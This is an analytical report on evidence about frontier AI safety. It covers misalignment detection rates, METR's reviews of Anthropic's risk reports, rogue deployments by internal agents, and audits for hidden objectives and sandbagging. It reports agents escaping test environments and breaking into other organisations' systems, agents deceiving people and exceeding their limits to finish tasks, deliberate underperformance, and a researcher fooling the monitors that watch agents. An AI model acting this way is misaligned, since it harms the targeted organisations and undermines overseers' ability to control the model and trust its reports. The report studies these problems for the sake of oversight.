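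Uncertainty about the detection rate, d, also makes a clean record less reassuring. Suppose a company thinks there is an 80% chance that d is 90% and a 20% chance that it is only 30%. If the chance of misalignment was 5% beforehand, a clean record lowers it to about 1.1%, more than twice what it would be if the company were certain that d was 90%.

Adding more checks may not help if they share the same weakness. Five independent checks that each detect 30% of misaligned models would together detect 83%, and a clean result from all five would lower the probability that the model is misaligned from 5% to 0.9%. If a model that can fool one check can fool them all, the probability would be 3.6%, the same as after one clean check. Anthropic's four supports for Claim 3 could have this problem, as can layers of safeguards that miss the same attacks.

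In April 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase the risk. From July onwards it found break-ins, including one by the later Mythos 5, that revealed more severe recklessness than its pre-release tests had detected. An agent might break into a company's systems out of recklessness, without a hidden plan or long-term goal. But if such behaviour were twice as likely from a seriously misaligned model as from a careless one, seeing it would double the odds of serious misalignment, raising the probability in the example from 0.5% to about 1%. The break-ins are also a reason to lower d, because Anthropic had missed the severity of recklessness that wasn't being hidden.

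Serious misalignment alone wouldn't cause a catastrophe, because the model would also need the ability and the opportunity to cause one. In discussing the April update, Redwood Research made this point, arguing that current assessments aren't critical because models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the results. On this view, the "low" rating may well be right, but mostly because today's agents aren't capable enough, with the alignment tests adding little support. Agents are improving fast, so it would be risky to base the next few ratings on their limited capability.

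Anthropic's explanation for moving to "low" is consistent with this. It thought its claims, taken at face value, still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because the cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision and says he would have made it even if he had accepted every claim. Anthropic raised the rating to account for the chance that the argument itself is wrong, which none of the eight claims covers.

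### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google organise their arguments around capability thresholds. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches a "High" level in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before the company can release it. An internal group reviews the evidence and advises OpenAI's leadership. In the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4.

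Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework also calls for a safety case review once a model reaches a critical level. For misalignment, Google asks whether the model has enough situational awareness and stealth to undermine human control if nobody adds further protections. Situational awareness here means a model's ability to work out and use the details of its own deployment, and stealth means its ability to get around basic oversight. As long as the model lacks enough of these abilities, Google can argue that it is unable to undermine human control.

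This is close to Anthropic's Claim 1 and has the same weakness, since a stealthy enough model might deliberately do badly on a test of stealth. The main difference is that a threshold gives a company a definite point at which to act, while Anthropic's report lays out all of its reasoning, so critics can say which step they doubt.

### METR's reviews of the misalignment case

METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measurements, has reviewed several of these arguments. Each time it agreed with Anthropic that catastrophe was unlikely, but it was much less satisfied with the reasoning.

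In March 2026, METR reviewed a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. It accepted that the risk was "very low but not negligible" but said several of the subclaims were weak without more analysis and experiments. It disagreed mainly about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment (d in the calculation above). METR thought evaluation awareness might be weakening the results. It also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. It recommended investigating evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning more deeply.

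METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This was reasonable to consider, but it turned out to be weaker evidence than it looked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of the same model had already carried out the January break-in. The break-in happened in testing, so METR's statement about public use was correct, but neither METR nor Anthropic knew about it when METR wrote its review.

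In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the misalignment section of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), they questioned the methodology but agreed that the risk was low.

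METR can accept Anthropic's conclusion while doubting the argument for it, because METR can have its own reasons, such as its measurements of what agents can do. Its agreement is therefore some evidence that the risk was low, but not that Anthropic's method would produce the right answer for a more dangerous model. A safety case is only useful if its conclusion would be different for an unsafe system.

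### When the tests run out

The dispute over automated research is about whether AI models are capable of it. Anthropic's reports treat AI that speeds up research and development as a separate threat, because rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries, or lead to catastrophe if the AI systems also had dangerous goals. In February Anthropic rated this risk "very low", arguing that Opus 4.6 was far from able to automate the work fully.

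To support a claim that a model lacks some capability, a developer needs a test that the model fails. A failure puts an upper limit on what the model can do, provided it performed as well as it could, whereas a pass shows only that it can do at least that much. Once models score close to the maximum, the test is saturated, and it can't distinguish a model that is slightly better than the test requires from one that could run a laboratory.

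Anthropic noted in February that its tests of research ability were saturating and that it hoped to develop new ones. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating. Because the tests were saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. Even if all 16 had given the same answer, and Anthropic had picked them at random, up to 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed. A larger survey would lower that figure, but it would still collect only the opinions of people who had used the model for a short time.

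By August the problem had made Anthropic less sure that its models were below the threshold for additional safeguards, and it raised the rating for automated research to "low". Webull reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate.

The measures on which scores could still rise gave conflicting results for Model 2. On a measure of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, which looks like a big step. On a general index of capability, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month's progress at the usual rate. Mowshowitz, who reports both figures, suspects that the second is too low because Anthropic built the model for internal work rather than general use. The first measure also produced an odd result, with the older Mythos Preview scoring 54.8%, higher than Mythos 5. Outside evaluators face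 the same difficulty. Kinniment and colleagues reported in November that the capabilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they improved rapidly.

### Was the early warning threshold crossed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is reached when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to speed it up. An early warning threshold is meant to come well before the danger, so that the company has time to strengthen its safeguards. In August, Anthropic said its models hadn't reached the automated research threshold.

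In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review alongside a longer study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR access to internal data for that study, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

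The public findings include an estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are now advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR attributes most of the acceleration, though probably not all of it, to AI. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without much human help.)

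Whether that amounts to a doubling depends on how much the overall pace has increased and on the comparison period. Suppose AI is responsible for 60% of the increase. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to 1.6 times the old rate, which is less than a doubling. If the pace has tripled, AI alone would have raised it to 2.2 times the old rate, which is more than a doubling. Researchers were already getting some help from AI in 2024 and 2025, so the speedup would be larger when measured against a world without AI than against those years. METR's estimate is also for October, when Anthropic had newer models than in July. Calling a doubling "plausible" therefore seems right.

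Cotra, who didn't carry out the study, went further and judged from reading it that the threshold had already been crossed. Many specialists had expected much less. Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Anthropic had also changed the wording of this threshold in the August report. Mowshowitz finds the new version harder to parse but acceptable. He no longer reads such thresholds literally, because he expects companies to reword a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it has crossed none. He judges their recent decisions fairly favourably, but would still prefer them to honour a threshold even when they think the case shouldn't count, because thresholds were set in advance to avoid arguing about them under pressure to release.

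If its models had crossed a threshold, Anthropic could no longer argue that they are safe because of their limited capabilities. It would have to show that its safeguards work or that the models can be trusted, the parts of its case that METR had already found weakest in March. Crossing a threshold wouldn't mean that the models were about to cause a catastrophe, and METR doesn't think they were.

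## What have independent assessors been able to check?

METR could dispute Anthropic's account of its own research speed only because Anthropic had let METR's staff see internal data. When a company cooperates, outside assessors can now check a lot, including its best unreleased models and the systems that monitor those models. But the company still largely decides what the assessors see and how much of the evidence they can publish.

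### Agents inside four companies

The broadest outside assessment so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which came out in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about what the models could do, how fast they were improving, and how staff used and monitored them. METR looked at how the companies were using AI internally over a month, so it could cover agents that no customer had access to. Most outside evaluations examine one model around the time of its release.

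METR examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without any human's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which correspond roughly to capability, propensity and the miss rate of the safeguards.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the agents could complete software projects that take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, as it is when rewriting a program or looking for security flaws. METR drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, which ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. The agents did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent, all of which an agent would need to stay hidden for long.

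To assess agents' motives, METR relied more on incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately, and on agents' cheating in its own tests. It put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits in order to finish, or to look as if they had. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. METR was still concerned because an agent could start a rogue deployment as a shortcut to finishing its task, even if it didn't secretly want power.

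METR thought that monitoring agents' reasoning was likely to work, because the best models still had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems. Real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied, and a determined opponent could defeat them. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so METR concluded that the models of the time would find it very hard to do the same. That judgement needs checking again, because newer models depend less on written reasoning.

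METR found that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

The reassuring half of this conclusion holds only if somebody investigates. When METR published it, Anthropic still didn't know about the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Assessors can't learn about such incidents from the company, even with full access to what it knows. The Hugging Face attack in July fits METR's conclusion better, because it wound down once many of the agents' runs had ended. It wasn't strictly a rogue deployment, though, since OpenAI had started the agents itself.

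The findings also became dated quickly. METR's assessment period ended on 16 March, and the report came out on 19 May. If agents' time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, they grew by about half over those two months. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

### What the companies could hold back

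The four companies had no right to approve METR's public report. This improved on earlier arrangements, under which METR had to submit some of its reports for approval. But a company could leave the pilot silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. It could also redact or anonymise that information. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective.

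The exit option makes the report less informative even if no company used it. If six companies had started and the two with the weakest safeguards had left, METR could have described the other four accurately without readers knowing that the sample was skewed. This bias would make internal agents look safer than they were. The possibility of it therefore casts little doubt on the finding that agents could start small rogue deployments, but more on the finding that they couldn't make those deployments robust.

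METR also limited what it reported, because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. Readers lose more from the missing comparisons than from the dropped claims, because customers would want comparisons when deciding whose agents to trust. METR stands by its conclusions, but says it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability and that future assessments need clearer standards for disclosure.

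### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR had deeper access for its November assessment of Anthropic, but Anthropic also redacted much more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from 12 August, with staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. Mowshowitz notes that the data also included forecasts of how a future model would perform.

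The public case that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before rests largely on AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny, METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone raised it to 1.8 times the old rate.

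Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. METR also found no bottleneck on progress, such as a shortage of data. It cautioned that the acceleration might be limited to well-specified tasks that software can grade, in which case messier work may not have sped up as much.

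A sceptical reader could conclude from the range of published estimates that the acceleration might be modest. METR also based its view on other evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes the analysis of bottlenecks. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

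This explanation is plausible, because evidence about what makes AI research faster would help a rival, and faster rivals would leave everyone less time to improve safeguards. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction served. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers have some idea of what is missing. Even the full evidence might not have settled the question, because much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it.

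METR's access was most useful for comparing what Anthropic said in public with what it said in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August *Risk Report*. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

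According to Chan and Huamani, METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. The public sentence was defensible, but it sounded much more certain than Anthropic's own analysis, and nobody who had only the public version could have noticed the difference. A factor of two was also the threshold Anthropic had set for automated research.

### Access on the company's terms

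METR's terms have varied a great deal, even within 2026.

| METR's work | What METR could see | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Four companies' best internal models and non-public information | Withdraw silently; redact |
| Hugging Face investigation, August | OpenAI's records, over six days on its premises | Redact |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment case, October | Anthropic's internal version of the *Risk Report* | Veto publication; redact |
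| Research acceleration assessment, November | Anthropic's internal data and staff, over eleven weeks | Redact, though METR could disclose that it had |

Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic did not veto the October review or redact any of it. But a company's veto power can influence a review even if the company never uses it, because the reviewers know about it as they write.

Anthropic has since given up that power and can't veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. On 15 October, while METR was still working on the acceleration assessment, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Six METR employees now have Anthropic equipment and a workspace in its offices, according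 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Under the new arrangement, evaluators see this information, and the public gets their conclusions and reasoning with some of the evidence. This rules out the worst case, in which a company suppresses an alarming conclusion. But the public may still see very little of the evidence, as the November redactions show.

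When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, first committed to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't meaningfully independent, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of them. It accepts no payment from these companies, but it uses the access and free computing they provide. Anthropic's own requirements for evaluators include independence from the company, but an organisation that needs a company's permission to study its models can hardly be fully independent of it.

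METR's November findings answer part of this criticism. In the month when Anthropic was planning to list its shares, METR reported publicly that the company had understated its acceleration and, in a separate review, that its models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. Social ties evidently didn't stop METR from publishing conclusions that Anthropic might have preferred to avoid. The objections about staff and authority are harder to answer. By Bot Mutiny's figures, the assessment took about half a year of one person's time to study one question at one company, and nobody had to act on the result.

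According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026), METR also found gaps in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting its production safeguards, but METR has not evaluated that claim. Findings like this go out of date whenever a company changes its system, so a right to repeat the assessment is much more useful than a single visit.

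### What the public can see

People who buy or use agents have far less information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, documents 30 highly agentic and widely used products. The researchers chose to study fewer agents in more depth, and focused on the most widely deployed ones because these probably have the greatest effect. For each product, they used public documents and correspondence with the developer to record information in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety.

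The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23.

Some of the other developers may have tested their agents thoroughly and kept the results private, and some may have published more since. But a hospital choosing an agent can't tell a developer that ran good tests and didn't publish the results from one that ran no tests. The developer of the underlying model may have published safety results, but these help only partly, because a model can behave differently once someone connects it to tools.

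A buyer may not learn much even from a published figure. *Before AI Agents Act, We Need Answers* (Joshi, 2025) gives the example of an early Anthropic agent that blocked 88% of prompt injection attempts in testing and let through the other 12%. A buyer would also need to know which attacks the test included and whether that failure rate was acceptable for the work in question.

### What the law allows

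No US federal framework requires companies to accept an independent assessment of the risks from their internal agents, according to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give assessors a right of access. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which also falls well short of inspection.

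The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and request access to the model, including its source code. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for refusing to cooperate.

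The Commission may soon use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, according to Reuters. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked the companies how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

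Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, but this is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market, and some of the Claude models involved in the incidents were early or unreleased versions. However, the exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when an agent attacked a real company. The developers could reply that they had meant to run a simulation and that "testing in real-world conditions" refers to planned trials.

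If read broadly, the exemption could cover much of what agents do inside AI companies before a release, which would leave a large gap. METR could examine such agents for the Frontier Risk Report only because four companies agreed.

### Should access be compulsory?

The main argument for compulsory access is that a company with more to hide has less reason to volunteer. A legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing silently. It could also partly solve the confidentiality problem, because a public body could read evidence that a company doesn't want its rivals to see. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would let legislators see the full November assessment and the company's other evidence about the pace of progress.

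Security is a more serious concern, since every organisation with access to a developer's secrets is another target for thieves. In August, METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its systems. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, attackers probed METR's infrastructure and tried but failed to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security.

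These attacks are a stronger reason to keep data inside the company than to keep assessors out, because an inspector can work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR's team at Anthropic does. Companies could also disclose some information at little risk, such as the share of an agent's work they monitor or the number of serious incidents they have found. Those figures would not help attackers or competitors very much, whereas describing an unpatched gap in a monitoring system could help an attacker, and disclosing training methods could help a competitor.

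Companies might become less forthcoming in other ways if the law required them to give assessors access. A member of Anthropic's staff proposed the test in which a METR researcher played a misbehaving model, and employees may be less inclined to suggest such tests to an inspector who can recommend a fine. A law could leave room for voluntary work like this by setting a minimum level of access and letting companies offer more.

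There is also a shortage of people able to do the inspections. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, so the regulator draws on the same small pool of experts as the companies' voluntary programmes. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, EconoTimes reports.

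Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for auditing. An accountant can check a company's books against settled rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could check. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be public, because researchers can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on judgements they can't examine.

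Her essay appeared six weeks before METR published an assessment with most of its best evidence removed. Compulsory access alone wouldn't let other researchers check the evidence, because a government inspector could see everything and publish only a verdict. Legislators would also need to decide which evidence companies must publish.

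## What evidence would show that safeguards are adequate?

Lawmakers need to know what evidence would be useful before they decide which evidence companies must publish. Researchers have proposed several kinds, each meant to help estimate a different unknown in the expected-harm formula. Some already exist in rough form, and all can be misleading.

### A stated limit on risk

A test result can show that safeguards are adequate only if someone has first said what result would count as a failure. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated risk tolerance still has one, because its choice of safeguards implies how much risk it accepts. But outsiders can't easily question a tolerance that is only implied.

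A usable statement of what counts as adequate would tie a limit on harm to a measurable requirement for the safeguards. Suppose a company promises at most a 1% chance per year that its agents cause $100 million of damage to outsiders, and estimates that the agents will make 1,000 attempts a year that could do so. Its safeguards can then miss at most one such attempt in 100,000. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 300,000 planted attempts without a miss. The company would also say what it will do if the tests fall short, such as withdrawing the agents' access to payments. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded comes close to such a statement.

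Such a number could still be falsely reassuring. The estimate of 1,000 attempts might be wrong by a factor of ten, and a company could pick a tolerance that its existing safeguards happen to meet. A limit for one company also doesn't account for the risk from others. If ten developers each allow themselves one such event per century, society should expect one per decade, even if it would accept only one per century.

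### Planting flaws to test the auditors

A clean audit is reassuring only if the auditors would have found a problem had there been one. Researchers can measure this by deliberately giving a model a hidden flaw and seeing which auditors find it. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) describes a test in which four teams investigated a model trained to pursue a secret objective, without knowing what it was. Three teams, which could study the model's internal workings and training data as well as converse with it, found the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model and did not find it.

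Three detections in four attempts give a 95% Wilson interval of about 30% to 95% for the detection rate. Anthropic's case for its models would be much stronger if the true rate were near the top of that range than near the bottom. Human teams also can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI auditor, which can start afresh each time. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on examples of it or on documents describing it, and then used two methods to train the model not to confess. The combinations made 56 models. The auditor, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times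 with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. It succeeded if any guess was right.

| Models and tools | Investigations that found the flaw |
|---|---|
| All models, conversation only | 35.5% |
| All models, best extra tool | 58.0% |
| Models trained on documents, weaker training against confession, best extra tool | 86.6% |
| The same models, average of all tools | 51.3% |
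| Models trained on examples, stronger training against confession, average of all tools | 22.2% |

If a model had a 5% chance of a serious flaw before the audit, a clean result would lower that chance to 0.7% at the highest detection rate in the table, but only to 3.9% at the lowest. On the hardest models, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than about two percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that developers should test auditing tools on many kinds of flawed model, because nobody knows which kind future models will resemble.

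Some tools made the auditor worse at finding flaws. One gave it summaries of conversations from an existing set of audit scenarios, many of which offered the model a chance to commit high-stakes sabotage. The auditor then spent much of its time investigating suspicions that the summaries raised, such as self-preservation, and missed flaws that it usually found by just talking to the model.

Success rates in a real audit may be higher or lower than these. Planted flaws can leave clearer traces inside a model than flaws that emerge gradually in training, which would make them easier to find. A better auditor than Haiku 4.5 might find more flaws, though a better model than Llama might hide more of them. All 56 models had a planted flaw, and the auditor always had to make ten guesses, so the success rates don't show how often it would report a flaw in a model that has none.

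The way researchers plant a flaw can affect whether an audit finds it as much as the auditor's skill does. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age. An auditor without access to the models' internal workings found the bias more often in models that expressed it more readily, with a rank correlation of 0.79 (1 would be a perfect match). A developer could therefore get a high detection rate by planting flaws that are easy to notice. Deliberate underperformance seems much harder to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors who could only converse with the models were unable to identify the ones that were deliberately underperforming.

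How much an audit's result shows also depends on the rule for declaring a problem. *CleanScore* (2026) simulated audits that check whether a model does suspiciously well on the public version of a benchmark, with a ten-point advantage planted in the data. With 200 audited questions, a simple statistical rule flagged the advantage in 96% of audits on one benchmark and 100% on another. The stricter rule that the researchers had planned to use flagged it in only 5% and 11%. The stricter rule hardly ever raised a false alarm, but it missed the planted advantage so often that a clean result would have been almost no evidence that a model had none.

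A convincing test of auditors would use copies of the model the developer is about to release. An outside group would use several methods to plant many different flaws in some copies, mix these with untouched copies, and publish how many flaws the auditors found and how many untouched copies they wrongly flagged. If the auditors found all of 30 varied flaws, the rule of three would put their miss rate for similar flaws below about 10%, with 95% confidence.

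### Switching a safeguard off

Running the same agent on the same work with a safeguard on and then off shows what difference the safeguard makes:

*effectiveness = 1 − (rate of harm with the safeguard on ÷ rate of harm with it off)*

SecureBio compared several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions with all the production safeguards, a version with the separate biology filters switched off, and one that also lacked the model's own biology safeguards. The fully protected versions refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early version with the filters off rarely refused these requests, though earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused them.

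The filters therefore provided nearly all the protection against these requests, and a test of the finished product would not have revealed this. OpenAI supplied updated versions a week after SecureBio sent its preliminary findings, and the updated model refused every request. This repair was quick and useful, but OpenAI knew which test had exposed the gap, and the honeypot experiments showed that a model can stop failing a test while keeping the underlying tendency. Testing the updated model on requests OpenAI had not seen would be a better check.

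Outsiders often get test results for a model with or without its safeguards, but not both. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so it shows how capable the models are but not how much the safeguards help. In April, the institute's experts had defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards after six hours of work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute couldn't properly test the final configuration.

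On-and-off comparisons also require many runs when harm is rare. If a safeguard halves the rate of harmful actions from 2% to 1%, a study needs about 2,300 runs with the safeguard and 2,300 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. If the rate without the safeguard is one in 100,000, as in the earlier example, the study needs about 4.7 million runs of each kind. Researchers can raise the rate by using tempting scenarios, but the result may not hold outside those scenarios.

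A company could test a new safeguard in real use by adding it for a random half of its customers and leaving the old ones on for everyone. It can't responsibly remove its only protection for the sake of a test. This design would measure what the new safeguard adds to the existing ones, which is what the company needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

### Predictions made in advance

Anthropic says its earlier models behaved in public use broadly as it had expected from its tests. This would be stronger evidence if the company had published its expectations beforehand, because people can easily misremember a vague expectation as a correct one. Before release, a developer could register how often it expects an agent to exceed its permissions or falsify a result in real use, and an outside group could later compare the forecast with the recorded rate. A series of accurate forecasts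 would show that the developer's tests predict how its agents behave in real use.

Developers don't seem to publish forecasts about their safeguards that can be scored yet. Individual researchers have published forecasts of capability and research speed, but Cotra's and Greenblatt's both turned out too low. In April 2026, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would raise the risk. This was a kind of prediction, but no one could score it because it gave no rate or date.

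Forecasts of disasters are nearly useless for this purpose. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a serious break-in at one in 1,000 per year and another at one in ten. A break-in would favour the second forecaster by 100 to 1, but a year without one would favour the first by only 1.1 to 1, and ten such years by less than 3 to 1. Developers would learn much faster by forecasting minor failures, which happen often enough to test the forecasts. Jones and colleagues' method for extrapolating rare behaviour could supply some of the numbers for these forecasts.

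Someone independent needs to score the forecasts, because a company that counts its own failures can make a low forecast seem accurate by not looking for them.

### Counting incidents and near misses

In September 2026, METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need "reliable, factual information about what we have actually observed from AI systems" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). METR had already documented 44 incidents in its Frontier Risk Report. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots them by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its limits and how much it did to avoid detection. This makes it easier to tell a clumsy shortcut from a cover-up.

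A list of incidents doesn't give a rate, though. If those 44 incidents came from a million tasks, they would amount to one in about 23,000. If they came from a billion, they would amount to one in 23 million. The number of tasks is only part of what is missing:

*true rate ≈ incidents found ÷ (number of tasks × share of incidents found)*

The method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can estimate the last term. Suppose users report 20 incidents and an automated search finds 30, with 10 on both lists. The search found half of the incidents that users reported, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 60. The two lists together contain 40, so about 20 remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both methods tend to find the same conspicuous cases. Anthropic's two searches of its transcripts both relied on Claude to read the records, so they could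 have missed the same incidents.

Near misses would add many more data points. They include harmful attempts that a safeguard caught or that failed only by luck. OpenAI's teams had seen agents break out of test environments in May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A shared record of such incidents might have led someone to investigate sooner. Aviation has collected confidential reports of near misses since the 1970s through a system run by NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. People who report a mistake also get some protection from penalties.

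That protection matters because incident counts are easy to misread. A company that improves its monitoring will report more incidents, and if a regulator treats the increase as a decline in safety, other companies will learn not to look for incidents.

### Finding out why an agent misbehaved

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed independent investigations of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, investigators would first establish facts such as which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, asking whether a particular training run rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

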